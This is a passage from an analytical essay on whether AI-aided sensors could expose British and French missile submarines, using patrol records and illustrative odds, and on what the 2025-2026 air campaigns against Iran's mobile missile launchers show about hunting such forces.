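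An attacker that finds the boat once in two months must still follow it until the day of a disarming strike, to know where it is then. A follower using passive sonar has to manoeuvre repeatedly to judge the distance, so it should be faster than its target and quiet at that speed. American submarines had that advantage over Soviet ones in the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain it over Russia and China. A Russian submarine following a British boat would need the same advantage.

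Drones are an alternative, and BASIC expected them to match a patrolling submarine's walking-to-jogging speed for months, but their power supplies still fall far short of that. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large underwater drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, which would take about 12 days. Drones could work in relays, but only if a fresh one was always close enough to receive the signal to take over. Stefanick estimates that if drones can signal over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres would require around 100,000 of them on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. The submarine might also hear the signals. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the danger from drones more seriously, but concedes that states now frequently fail to find one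 another's submarines.

Fixed microphones need no propulsion. When asked whether AI could ever make every submarine detectable, Roberts said it would take "billions" of sensors, at every depth. That estimate was for all the world's oceans, and one patrol area could need far fewer. If each sensor could hear a missile submarine 10 kilometres away at any depth, about 25,000 would roughly cover 10 million square kilometres. At one kilometre, it would take 2.5 million. The number falls with the square of the range, so better software could again save an attacker a lot of money. The attacker would still have to lay, power and connect tens of thousands of devices across an ocean that NATO navies patrol.

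Russia would have to build a larger network than the one Britain is planning, and farther from home. Britain's experience suggests how hard that would be. Its planned Atlantic Bastion network would use sensors and uncrewed vessels to detect Russian submarines heading into the North Atlantic. Roberts told the committee that it rested on "promises and vapourware", and Brett Phaneuf, who builds uncrewed submarines, thought it might be five or six years away.

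### What the confidence in British boats rests on

Aitken told the committee that the invulnerability of the Vanguard class, Britain's present missile submarines, was "absolutely unchallenged". He had tried to find them in exercises and called them "disappointingly quiet". In 2009 HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine *Le Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, and Stefanick cites the collision as a sign that such boats are hard to detect even at very close range. It may also mean that the two navies favoured the same waters, in which case an attacker may have less ocean to search.

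Aitken's evidence is valuable because it involves real submarines, but a navy can't easily know that nobody is following its boats, because a good follower stays hidden. Exercises against friendly vessels also don't establish what a Russian one can do, and Aitken himself called Russia's newest submarines first rate.

Geography also helps the British. Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, defended American missile submarines on the grounds that they are quiet and favoured by geography. Stefanick explains that American boats have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, whereas Russian submarines heading for the Atlantic have to pass Norway's seabed sensors. Much of this applies to Britain, whose boats are also close to the open Atlantic. The two arguments are not fully independent, since Cote commented on Stefanick's paper.

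A Russian submarine searching the Atlantic can itself be found. If NATO is four times as likely to find the Russian submarine in a given week as the Russian submarine is to find the British missile boat, there is an 80 per cent chance that NATO succeeds first. The British can also use decoys, jam radar satellites, or have another submarine check whether the missile boat is being followed. AI can help them too. Phaneuf told the committee that the best recent use of advanced software he had seen was to design quieter submarine parts, though the gains were "percentage points at best".

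Warming seas may make submarines harder to detect. Aitken said that a warming Atlantic would shorten detection ranges, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will alter how sound travels under water and so affect submarine warfare.

Many people in this debate have a stake in it. Aitken spent his career in submarines and now works for Thales, which makes sonar. Phaneuf would profit if people believed drones could find any submarine, but he told the committee that drones would not make the ocean transparent, which gives his testimony some weight. Stefanick has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, and the Pentagon cleared his paper for release. On the other side, BASIC wanted Britain to reconsider Trident. Defense One (2020) observed that American advocates of land-based missiles often stress hypothetical breakthroughs in detecting submarines.

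Few of the numbers that either side cites were measured on real submarines. The sonar ranges for the Miyako Strait are model predictions, the radar result is a simulation, and the power needed for lidar comes from a published model. Stupples cites a sea trial in which the US Navy's uncrewed ship *Sea Hunter* tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. That is an achievement in following a submarine, but it provides little evidence about finding a nuclear missile submarine somewhere in an ocean.

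Chinese and Russian forces held a larger ASW exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that the two forces shared ocean conditions and tracking data in real time. They call the exercise an early demonstration of a network that China plans to spread across several seas. The exercise addressed communication, one of the hardest steps, but it took place in the western Pacific, close to both countries' bases.

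The best measurements of how easily submarines can be detected are probably secret. Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, says it uses full-scale tests at sea to check its models of how detectable attack submarines are. Governments with access to such results may know of a weakness or strength that outsiders have missed.

An attacker could also avoid the search by following the boat from port, as American submarines did with Soviet ones in the Cold War.

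## The British and French submarines from base to patrol

British and French missile submarines are easiest to find when they are leaving base or returning to it. Russia knows where every patrol begins, and if it could follow a boat out of port, it would not have to search the Atlantic. Britain's four Vanguard-class boats sail from Faslane, on a sea loch west of Glasgow, and the navy handles their warheads at Coulport, on the next loch. Britain keeps at least one armed missile submarine on patrol at all times, a practice called continuous at-sea deterrence, so every few months one boat has to leave and another has to return. France does the same from Île Longue, a peninsula near Brest.

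### Leaving the Clyde

The start of a British patrol is hard to keep secret. *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026), a log by Nukewatch campaigners who watch the Clyde bases, records one boat leaving Faslane on 12 April 2026 and another returning on 18 April. There is usually earlier warning too, because the outgoing boat begins a series of exercises and drills about a month before a patrol. The boat it relieved returns a few days after it leaves.

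The handover before that also had an overlap of about six days. The UK Defence Journal reported a submarine's return on 1 October 2025. Forces News' *Record-breakers* gave the length of the next patrol as 205 days, and counting back from 18 April puts its start on about 25 September.

An opponent doesn't need AI to learn this timetable, because campaigners on the shore already work out most of it. Software that checked satellite images and shipping data every hour might spot the preparations sooner. The campaigners can't see where the boat goes next, however. According to the UK government's *Defence Secretary backs Britain's nuclear deterrent for generations to come*, only a select few of the crew know that.

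The first leg is still fairly predictable. Army Recognition describes the boats passing through constrained waters, with escorts where required, before reaching deeper areas. A submarine from Faslane must travel through more than 100 kilometres of sheltered water. If it then turns north-west for the Atlantic, it passes between Scotland and Northern Ireland through a channel about 20 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

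Suppose a Russian submarine waits in that channel and can hear a quiet boat up to 3 kilometres away on either side. It covers 6 of the channel's 20 kilometres, so it has about a 30 per cent chance of hearing the boat go by. With the same detection range, one submarine searching 10 million square kilometres of open Atlantic for two months would have about a 0.9 per cent chance. If AI doubled the detection range, the chance would rise to 60 per cent in the channel and 1.7 per cent in the open ocean. Better sonar software therefore helps an opponent who waits near the exit much more than one who searches at random.

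But the Russian submarine would be waiting in busy water that British forces patrol, and its chance of detecting a departing submarine would fall quickly if it moved farther from the exit. If the sea opens into a quarter-circle beyond the exit, the arc it has to watch from 100 kilometres out is 157 kilometres long. A single submarine with a detection range of 3 kilometres would cover 4 per cent of that arc.

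The Royal Navy uses ships and aircraft to shield its missile submarines. The frigate HMS St Albans, which specialises in hunting submarines, spent nearly 150 days from April 2025 in home waters, the North Atlantic, the Norwegian Sea and the Arctic. Its work included many patrols to safeguard the deterrent, according to the Royal Navy's *Plymouth frigate HMS St Albans completes gruelling North Atlantic mission* (2025). But satellites can see frigates and aircraft, and software that learned how they usually gather before a submarine departs could predict the next departure.

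### Checking for a follower

The best escort for this purpose is an attack submarine. Like a missile submarine, it is nuclear-powered, but its job is to hunt ships and other submarines. Missile submarines sometimes rely on one to make sure that no foreign submarine is tracking them as they deploy. Submariners call this "delousing", according to the UK Defence Journal. The attack submarine can wait beside the route, let the missile submarine pass and listen for anything following it.

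Britain has very few attack submarines to spare. *Departure of penultimate Astute-class boat for sea trials* (Felstead, 2026) reports that only one of the seven Astute-class boats was at sea. This was HMS Agamemnon, which left its shipyard on 23 September 2026 and was just starting its trials. HMS Anson was waiting for maintenance, HMS Audacious was coming out of a long maintenance period, and HMS Astute had begun an overhaul that will probably take years. HMS Ambush had last put to sea in August 2022 and HMS Artful in mid-2023. The seventh boat was still under construction.

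This count comes from an outsider, and the Ministry of Defence declines to comment on such reports. *UK MoD signs GBP 8.7 billion nuclear submarine maintenance contract* (Willett, 2026) also mentions assessments that the navy has occasionally had no attack submarine available. This is weak confirmation, because both articles appeared on the website Warsight and the second relies on the site's earlier reporting. Still, submarines' long absences from the sea are easy to observe, and the government's spending plans suggest the same problem.

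Allies can help Britain find Russian submarines. The UK Defence Journal discusses an unconfirmed claim that Britain has turned to the United States for delousing, and NATO aircraft and seabed sensors hunt Russian submarines whether or not a British attack submarine is at sea. But a shortage of British attack submarines still reduces NATO's advantage. If it halves NATO's assumed four-to-one advantage in finding the other side first, NATO's chance of succeeding falls from 80 to 67 per cent, even if Russia's sensors do not improve.

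### Holding contact for seven months

A Russian submarine that detects the boat near the exit must then keep track of it. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance each day of losing contact for good. The chance that it is still following would be 55 per cent after 30 days, 30 per cent after 60 days and 1 per cent after 217 days. Russia could attack soon after making contact, but it would then have to time the war around a British submarine's schedule.

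A modest improvement in tracking could matter a great deal here. If AI reduced the daily risk of losing contact from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the follower's chance of lasting 217 days would rise from 1 to 34 per cent. The effect is large because the follower has to keep contact every day. The missile boat therefore needs to escape only once, and a later check by a friendly submarine or aircraft may enable it to do so.

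HMS Vengeance left on 12 April 2026 and returned on 15 November, after 217 days. One advantage of such long patrols is that submarines pass through the exit less often. A navy that changed boats every three months would send one out four times a year, giving a waiting submarine four chances to start following, whereas with 217-day patrols a boat leaves less than twice a year.

Long deployments also wear out the boat. *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) includes photographs of the returning boat covered in algae, with rust and many missing anechoic tiles. These tiles absorb sonar pulses and reduce the noise escaping from the hull. Missing tiles are typical after a long deployment, and Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, saw the hull's condition as a sign of a job well done.

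Nobody outside the navy can say how much easier Vengeance had become to hear. If the damage doubled the intensity of the sound it gave off, a microphone in open water could detect the submarine from about 40 per cent farther away, which would help Russia just as a better sonar would.

### Too few boats in the cycle

The long patrols seem to result mainly from poor maintenance rather than a wish to avoid the exit from base. Navy Lookout's *Royal Navy Vanguard-class submarine comes home after breaking the record* (2025) noted that the last eight patrols had all exceeded five months. Singsit's *UK Trident submarine completes record 217-day patrol amid fleet strain* (2026) describes the latest as far longer than intended in the original design.

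| Patrol | Length |
|---|---|
| Ended September 2023 | 194 days |
| Late August 2024 to March 2025 | 204 days |
| March to 1 October 2025 | More than 200 days |
| About 25 September 2025 to 18 April 2026 | 205 days |
| 12 April to 15 November 2026 | 217 days |

If k boats take turns keeping one at sea and each patrol lasts T days, a boat has about (k − 1)T days between patrols for repairs and exercises. If these take 210 days, three boats need patrols of 105 days, while two boats need patrols of 210 days.

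Britain has four boats, but HMS Victorious is in a long refit at Devonport, so at most three can share the patrols. One would expect seven-month patrols if only two boats were sharing them, but three boats could also produce patrols of that length if each spent about 14 months between them.

Long patrols then make the problem worse. Altman and Newdick point out that vessels that stay out longer typically need more time in port afterwards. If every boat needed 120 days of work after a patrol, plus 0.4 days for each day at sea, three boats could keep one always at sea with 75-day patrols. With only two boats, patrols would have to last 200 days, because each boat would need 200 days of work while the other was at sea.

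Nukewatch saw one boat leave Coulport on 12 October 2026 and another leave Faslane on 14 October, while Vengeance was still on patrol. Three boats had last been at sea together in late 2022. The group thought an exercise was the most likely explanation, followed by a trip to the American base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to collect missiles. It also considered a breakdown, a threat to the base and an approaching international crisis. Edwards (2026) reported in *UK 'escalating nuclear tensions' with Trident submarines* that the ministry made no official comment, although naval sources confirmed to newspapers on 27 October that three boats were at sea.

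Having three boats at sea does not necessarily mean the fleet has capacity to spare. Altman and Newdick cite a Navy Lookout report that the boat due to replace Vengeance developed an unspecified problem and had to return to Faslane for help. Vengeance had to stay out at least a week longer than planned. Shortly after the 2022 episode, The Sun reported that a fire had forced HMS Victorious to abandon a patrol.

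A breakdown could weaken the British guarantee more than a large improvement in Russian sensors. Suppose that on a given day Russia has a 2 per cent chance of knowing the patrolling boat's position well enough to sink it. If better sensors doubled that figure, Britain's chance of keeping the boat that day would fall from 98 to 96 per cent. If instead the patrolling boat broke down and its replacement needed three weeks of repairs, every British missile submarine would spend those three weeks in port, where an attacker could find it without sonar.

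A three-week gap is only 6 per cent of a year, but an attacker can choose when to strike. It might also know about the gap, because people on shore could see a boat return when no other had left. To exploit the gap, Russia would have to be ready to attack at short notice and sure that no second boat had left unseen.

How often such a gap would arise depends mostly on whether a replacement is ready, as some invented rates illustrate. If a boat has a one in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that forces it home, Britain should expect one such fault about every three years. A gap would then arise about once in 27 years if a replacement were ready 90 per cent of the time, but about every five or six years if one were ready only half the time. The British government says that it has kept a boat on patrol without a break for more than 55 years, but one would expect to see long patrols and late replacements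 before such a record ended.

On 26 November 2026, Britain's defence ministry made public a five-year, £8.7 billion maintenance contract with the engineering company Babcock. Announcing the contract, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said, "The deterrent is only as strong as our ability to keep it at sea." According to Willett, the contract rewards faster work and covers sites in Bristol, Plymouth and Scotland. The money addresses a bottleneck in maintenance. Felstead reports that the Clyde base has a single lift for raising submarines out of the water, and that the government has ordered three floating dry docks for £6 billion.

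If two boats share the patrols, reducing each boat's time in port from 210 to 150 days would also shorten each patrol by 60 days. But the new docks will take years. William Alberque, an analyst at the Pacific Forum research institute, told Altman and Newdick that Britain needs at least one more boat.

### Russian submarines and Atlantic Bastion

Russia is active in the waters that British boats have to cross. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that the frigate HMS Somerset shadowed the Russian ship Yantar north through the North Sea towards the Faroe Islands for eight days that November. The frigate also tracked many submarines that the navy considered a threat to British waters and undersea infrastructure. Yantar belongs to the Main Directorate of Deep Sea Research, known by its Russian initials GUGI, which runs specialist ships and deep-diving submarines separately from the main Russian navy.

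In August 2026 General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the First Sea Lord and head of the Royal Navy, said that Britain and its allies "are struggling to contain very capable submarines" (Allison, 2026, *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs*). He described GUGI as an arm of the Russian state whose purpose is to destroy undersea infrastructure, especially as a war approaches.

Jenkins's remarks matter for the start of a patrol. A Russian submarine that NATO has lost track of could be waiting beyond the North Channel, and ships that can work on cables at great depth could probably also place listening devices near a submarine's route. But Jenkins was talking about Russian submarines and threats to cables and pipelines, and he did not say that Russia had tracked a British missile boat. A navy that has trouble following Russian submarines may still hide its own very well.

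Britain's main answer is Atlantic Bastion, a planned network of sensors and uncrewed vessels that witnesses before the Commons Defence Committee thought was years from working. The UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia* presented it as a mix of autonomous vessels, AI, warships and aircraft to protect cables and pipelines. The Royal Navy (2025) wants it to find, track and, if required, act against Russian threats. Allison writes that it is also meant to protect the areas where British nuclear submarines patrol, though this is the journalist's wording and not a quotation from Jenkins. The same sensors could serve both purposes.

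The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Atlantic Bastion* (2025) describes how the plan is meant to work. In the first phase, contractors run the sensors, and algorithms sort the data before passing it to a naval operations centre for analysis. In the second, the navy owns and operates uncrewed vessels, some carrying weapons or other means of acting against a submarine. Crewed ships would then be free for other work, which could include escorting a missile submarine or investigating a contact near its route.

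Russian submarines coming from the Arctic have to cross the line from Greenland through Iceland to Scotland, which includes roughly 1,100 kilometres of water, so Britain can watch that line instead of a whole ocean. If each sensor could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, about 55 would cover the line. Russia would need tens of thousands of them to cover 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic. Real sensors would detect quiet submarines at shorter ranges and some would fail, so Britain would need many more than 55, but covering the line would still take far fewer sensors than covering the ocean.

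If the network worked, the navy could warn a missile boat away from a Russian submarine or send an aircraft to chase the submarine off. The UK government (2026) has also set aside an extra £100 million for its submarine-hunting P-8 aircraft. But a network that can detect Russian submarines may also detect British ones, and an enemy who broke into its data might learn when a missile boat had passed and in which direction. The navy will have to guard against this to keep the network from becoming a common-mode failure itself.

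### France's boats and the larger arsenal

French patrols also begin at a known place, and sometimes at a roughly known time. When President Emmanuel Macron spoke at Île Longue on 2 March 2026, he stood in front of *Le Téméraire* and said it would put to sea within days. French leaders evidently rely on the submarine losing any follower after it leaves, rather than on keeping its departure date secret.

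According to the Ministère des Armées brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, France has four *Le Triomphant*-class missile submarines and has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea since 1972. Others can follow at short notice. The crews first serve on attack submarines, so they have experience of hunting as well as hiding.

The boats' M51 missiles have a range of about 10,000 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from half the Earth's surface, including all of the North Atlantic. A French submarine can strike Russia from almost anywhere it is likely to patrol, without moving towards the Russian coast, where an opponent could concentrate its search. The latest version, the M51.3, entered service in autumn 2025 with a new warhead. The first of the next class of submarines, *L'Invincible*, is due to sail in 2036.

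In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads and that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. The increase is the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. Macron gave four reasons: improvements in rivals' defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the risks of nuclear proliferation. The defence ministry's brochure also refers to more complex threats and better defences.

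Neither mentions the danger of opponents finding the submarines. Macron described them as blending into the oceans and guaranteeing a permanent ability to strike. This is only weak evidence that he isn't worried about detection, since a president speaking at the submarine base would be unlikely to announce that the boats were becoming easier to find. Héloïse Fayet, a nuclear specialist at the French research institute Ifri, however, argues in the institute's *France has a new nuclear doctrine of 'forward deterrence' for Europe* that France's threat to retaliate becomes harder to believe as Russia improves its air defences and as methods of hunting submarines and intercepting missiles advance.

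The warhead increase fits the stated reasons better than a fear of anti-submarine warfare. Before the increase, France had about 240 warheads for three sets of submarine missiles, or roughly 80 for each boat in service. If missile defences stopped half of a boat's warheads, 40 would arrive. Adding 20 warheads to the boat would raise that to 50 but would not help the boat survive.

Keeping the warhead total secret also does little to hide the force. An attacker planning a disarming strike needs to know how many boats and bases to hit, and the ministry still publishes both. Secrecy makes it harder to estimate how many warheads would land if a boat escaped, which may strengthen deterrence a little. Fayet calls the decision debatable because France could lose legitimacy when it asks other countries to be open.

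Macron's plans for aircraft deal more clearly with survivability. Under what he calls "forward deterrence", France could send parts of its strategic air force to allied countries in certain circumstances. He compared this with submarines disappearing into the ocean and said that an "archipelago of forces" across Europe would complicate an enemy's calculations. Fayet interprets the dispersal as a way to help the aircraft survive. France would keep sole control over any decision to use the weapons, and Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes this as one of the plan's aims.

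Two French squadrons of nuclear-armed Rafales operate mainly from Saint-Dizier, Istres and Avord. The brochure gives a figure of more than 20 aircraft, but it is unclear whether this is the total or the number in each squadron. The aircraft can use other airfields, and tankers extend their range. Naval Rafales can also carry nuclear missiles from the aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, but only when the president activates that force.

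If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the three main bases, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 73 per cent chance of destroying all three. If France spread the force over ten bases, the chance of destroying all of them would fall to 35 per cent. This benefit depends on moving missiles as well as aircraft. Fayet notes that Macron spoke of "elements" of the air force and did not explicitly mention sending warheads abroad. A Rafale in Poland without its missile would be much like a Pakistani launcher whose warhead is still in a depot.

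### Losing the boat on patrol

An enemy could sink the patrolling boat quietly, before any wider war, or as part of a general attack on the whole force. Britain or France would have quite different forces left in each case.

If a missile submarine were sunk quietly, its government might not know at once. A submarine on patrol listens for orders but normally avoids transmitting, so its silence would not indicate a loss. If Britain learned of the loss, it would need to send another boat, and how soon it could do so would depend on the maintenance queue. A boat that had just finished its exercises might leave within days, while one under repair might need months. France says it can send additional boats at short notice, and it could put its aircraft on alert in the meantime.

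| After losing the boat on patrol | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Other missile submarines | 3, usually two at Faslane and one in refit | 3, some of which can sail at short notice |
| Its own nuclear aircraft | None | About 50, mostly at three air bases |
| Aircraft with American bombs | Planned F-35As | None |

In a general surprise attack, the boats in port would be a poor backup. Faslane, Devonport and Île Longue are fixed targets, and several boats at one jetty could be lost together. Britain would probably have no nuclear weapons left that it could use on its own authority. It would be far better off with two or three boats at sea, as in October 2026, but it can't count on that.

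The planned British F-35As would not change this much. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 of these aircraft, which can carry American B61 nuclear bombs, and join NATO's nuclear mission. The aircraft would give NATO another option, but their base would be another target for an attacker. The bombs would belong to the United States, and Britain could not use them without the American president's approval, so the aircraft would be no substitute for a second submarine at sea if Britain had to retaliate alone.

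France's aircraft are a real second force, because the French president alone controls them and they do not depend on the submarines. If a surprise attack destroys every boat in port and has a 5 per cent chance of finding and sinking each country's patrolling boat, Britain has a 5 per cent chance of losing its entire nuclear force. France would lose its entire force only if the attack also destroyed all three of its main air bases, which lowers its risk to about 3.6 per cent. Spreading its aircraft and missiles over ten bases would lower the risk to about 1.7 per cent.

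These figures probably make the aircraft look more effective than they would be. Surviving Rafales would still have to take off from damaged runways, meet their tankers and get through Russian air defences, while submarine-launched missiles would have to do none of this. The aircraft are also most useful when there is warning. The brochure describes preparing them in steps that include moving the Rafales to the nuclear bases, fitting the missiles and perhaps dispersing the aircraft again. A surprise attack could come before any of this had happened.

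The two countries could also cover for each other to some extent. In their Northwood declaration of July 2025, they agreed that their nuclear forces are independent but can be coordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. If they coordinated their patrols, France could send out an extra boat when a British replacement was late. An attacker could then rely on sinking the British boat only if it was confident that France would not retaliate for a strike on Britain.

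## The hunt for Iran's mobile launchers in 2025 and 2026

India, Pakistan and North Korea depend more on mobile launchers than on submarines, and the best recent evidence on whether an attacker can find such launchers comes from Iran. Israel bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel bombed it for 38 days from 28 February 2026. In both wars, the attackers' main aims included destroying the vehicles that carry and fire Iran's ballistic missiles.

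Hunting Iran's launchers was much like hunting a nuclear force, except that Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers could tolerate missing some. The attackers had excellent aircraft and current AI, and the launcher crews were hiding to save their lives, which no exercise can reproduce. Missile Matters' *Race to the Bottom* (2026) calls the 2025 campaign arguably the first successful large-scale effort to hit mobile launchers from the air. In 1991, the US Air Force could not confirm that it had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile launchers.

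### Drones over the tunnel entrances

The hunt depended on control of the air. Israel began weakening Iran's air defences in 2024, when it struck the radar of a Russian-made S-300 missile battery near Isfahan. Iran's other defences were probably brittle and poorly connected, according to *Shallow Ramparts*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study of the June 2025 war. Within days of the war's start, Israel claimed full air superiority.

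Large, slow drones could then stay over Iran for hours. FPRI's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) says Israel kept armed drones constantly over important areas and hit some launchers shortly before they could fire. The United States used drones similarly in 2026. FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) examined more than 35 videos of American strikes. The videos typically show a drone or aircraft following a target, often marking it with a laser, until a guided weapon hits it. The United States lost up to 11 drones, including at least one in a hangar in Jordan.

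The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that a launcher was most exposed after it left its tunnel to fire. Crews prepare inside "missile cities", networks of tunnels under mountains, where loading a missile and entering its flight data takes at least an hour. They then drive out to a firing site. At a site they have prepared and practised on, they can fire in as little as 10 minutes, but a roadside or field may add another 30. Satellites can detect the heat of the launch and pass the position to drones and aircraft overhead. The crew then has to pack up and hide a vehicle that may be 20 metres long.

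The attackers caught many launchers as they came out of the tunnels. They also bombed the entrances. *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, reports that they targeted the bulldozers Iran used to dig back in. The Irish Times saw signs that the attackers also deliberately left a few entrances open and watched them.

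The United States blocked tunnel entrances because it had few bombs that could reach deep tunnels and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, according to *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials described the results as mixed.

Iran also dispersed some launchers to barns and woods. This did not always work. *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes* (Hilotin, 2026) describes American footage of strikes on launchers under bridges and trees and in towns. Lorries bringing new missiles could also reveal a hiding place. But The Jerusalem Post reported that one area around water infrastructure had been quiet for most of nearly three weeks when a missile team emerged from it and fired at Israel.

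### What AI is known to have done

The best-known AI tool in the 2026 war was the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that brings video, satellite images and intelligence reports together on one screen. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists its tasks, which cover nearly the whole targeting cycle and include recognising and tracking objects, directing sensors, matching weapons to targets and assessing damage. According to Defense One (2026), the system included Anthropic's language model Claude.

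American officials have mostly talked about speed and volume. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, with humans making the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that American forces had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

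Israel has been a little more specific about launchers. ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* describes a system called Tashan that identifies launchers in Iran immediately after they fire, so that aircraft can quickly destroy them. All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war* reports that another system, LOCHEM, helped set priorities and plan whole waves of strikes. Israel also used AI agents, but a senior officer would not tell ynet which systems used them.

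Nobody has published the figures that would show how much AI helped with the hunt, such as how many launchers it found that human analysts would have missed and how often it mistook a lorry or decoy for a launcher. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor (2026). The count of 13,000 targets is a poor guide because it also includes ships and factories. Token counts measure only how much people used the software.

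AI probably helped the attackers keep up with video from so many drones. The senior officer told ynet that Israel could not have run an operation on this scale without it, but he was describing his own army's programme. The campaign also benefited from air superiority and years of spying, so outsiders can't separate AI's contribution from the rest.

Faster targeting also doesn't help when the data are old. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base in the town of Minab and killed at least 175 people. Breaking Defense attributes the strike to intelligence that was reportedly out of date. Information about a mobile launcher can be out of date within minutes, much sooner than information about a fixed building such as a school.

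### Destroyed, buried or recovered

On 6 March 2026, after a week of war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) estimated that more than 60 per cent of Iran's missile launchers were out of action (Shoval, 2026, *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out*). By 11 March, its estimate was about two-thirds (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). If both figures are right, the attackers' progress slowed, and they put only about a sixth of the remaining launchers out of action in those five days.

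Mauro Gilli, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, had expected Iran's position to get steadily worse because more aircraft would be hunting each remaining launcher. The slowdown suggests that the surviving launchers were harder to find. They may also have stopped moving. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) that Iran could be preserving launchers by firing less. Either way, it was a mistake to assume that the first week's rate of loss would continue. An analyst quoted by National Security Journal calculated early in the war that, at that rate, Iran would be unable to fire from mobile launchers by the end of the week, but it was still firing regular barrages in April.

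American intelligence estimates were much less optimistic than the IDF's. The table adds a May estimate from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*, which originally appeared in The Washington Post. The last column assumes that every estimate started from Israel's total of about 470 launchers, but the American ones may not have.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Estimate | Counting rule | Launchers left |
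|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Shoval | IDF: over 60% out of action | "Neutralized" | 100–200, by the IDF's own estimate |
| About 19 March | The Jerusalem Post | Two IDF sources: 60% or 75% out of action | "Destroyed or neutralized" | About 190 or 120 |
| Early April | Britzky and colleagues | Israeli officials: 20–25% operational | Leaves out buried launchers | About 95–120 |
| Early April | Britzky and colleagues | US intelligence: about half intact | May include buried launchers | About 235 |
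| 7 May | The Philadelphia Inquirer, from The Washington Post | US official: about 75% retained | Share of the pre-war inventory; treatment of buried launchers not stated | About 350 |
| 12 May | The Philadelphia Inquirer, from The New York Times | US intelligence: about 70% retained | Launchers Iran "still fields"; treatment of buried launchers not stated | About 330 |

Much of the gap could come from launchers that were trapped but undamaged. If the attackers had wrecked 30 per cent of the force and buried or disabled another 45 per cent, Israel could correctly report that 75 per cent was out of action, and the United States could correctly report that Iran retained 70 per cent.

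Iran could also recover what the attackers had buried but not destroyed. By May it had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites, which American intelligence judged "partially or fully operational". In an Israeli report from June, *המערך שוקם, המטחים הצטמצמו*, Heller (2026) also wrote that Iran had dug its missile force out of the tunnels and restored it.

Digging out buried launchers would not explain the rise from a half to 70 per cent or more if the American estimate for April already included them. Iran may have repaired damaged launchers, or the April estimate may have been too low.

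The size of Iran's launcher force was also uncertain. In June 2025 Israel first claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, or a third of the force, according to Ukrinform's *Israel claims it destroyed third of Iran’s ballistic missile launchers*, which implies a total of about 360. Israel National News later reported over 250 destroyed, or about 55 per cent, which implies at least 450. Israel had either discovered more launchers during the war or changed what it was counting.

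An attacker planning a disarming strike could not accept this much doubt. The two IDF sources' estimates in March 2026 differed by about 70 launchers, more than the 50 land-based missiles in Israel's own nuclear force. What Iran had left was still uncertain in November, when American officials estimated that it had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reported that they had low confidence even in that range.

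### A launcher that fires once

A nuclear launcher has to fire only once to retaliate, so losses spread over several weeks are weak evidence of whether an attacker could have prevented that first shot. Iran fired 428 ballistic missiles on the first day of the 2026 war and 24 eleven days later, according to a count by the American think tank JINSA cited in The Common Sense's *How America and Israel are Dismantling Iran's Missile Arsenal*. That decline was a great success for Israel and the Gulf states, but it would have come far too late if the missiles had been nuclear.

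Missile defences would have stopped many of them. In June 2025 Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel and analysts identified 50 to 60 impacts, so roughly one in nine got through. At that rate, a nuclear force that launched 50 missiles would land five or six. Even Israel's highest claim for the third week of the 2026 war, 75 per cent, was far below the 99.8 per cent needed for a reliable disarming strike on 50 launchers.

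Some of the losses in that 75 per cent must also have come after the launcher had fired. Tashan finds a launcher by its launch, which helps prevent a second shot but can't prevent the first. The published totals combine launchers hit before they had ever fired with those hit afterwards. Neither government has published the size of the first group, which is the one that matters for judging the danger to a nuclear force.

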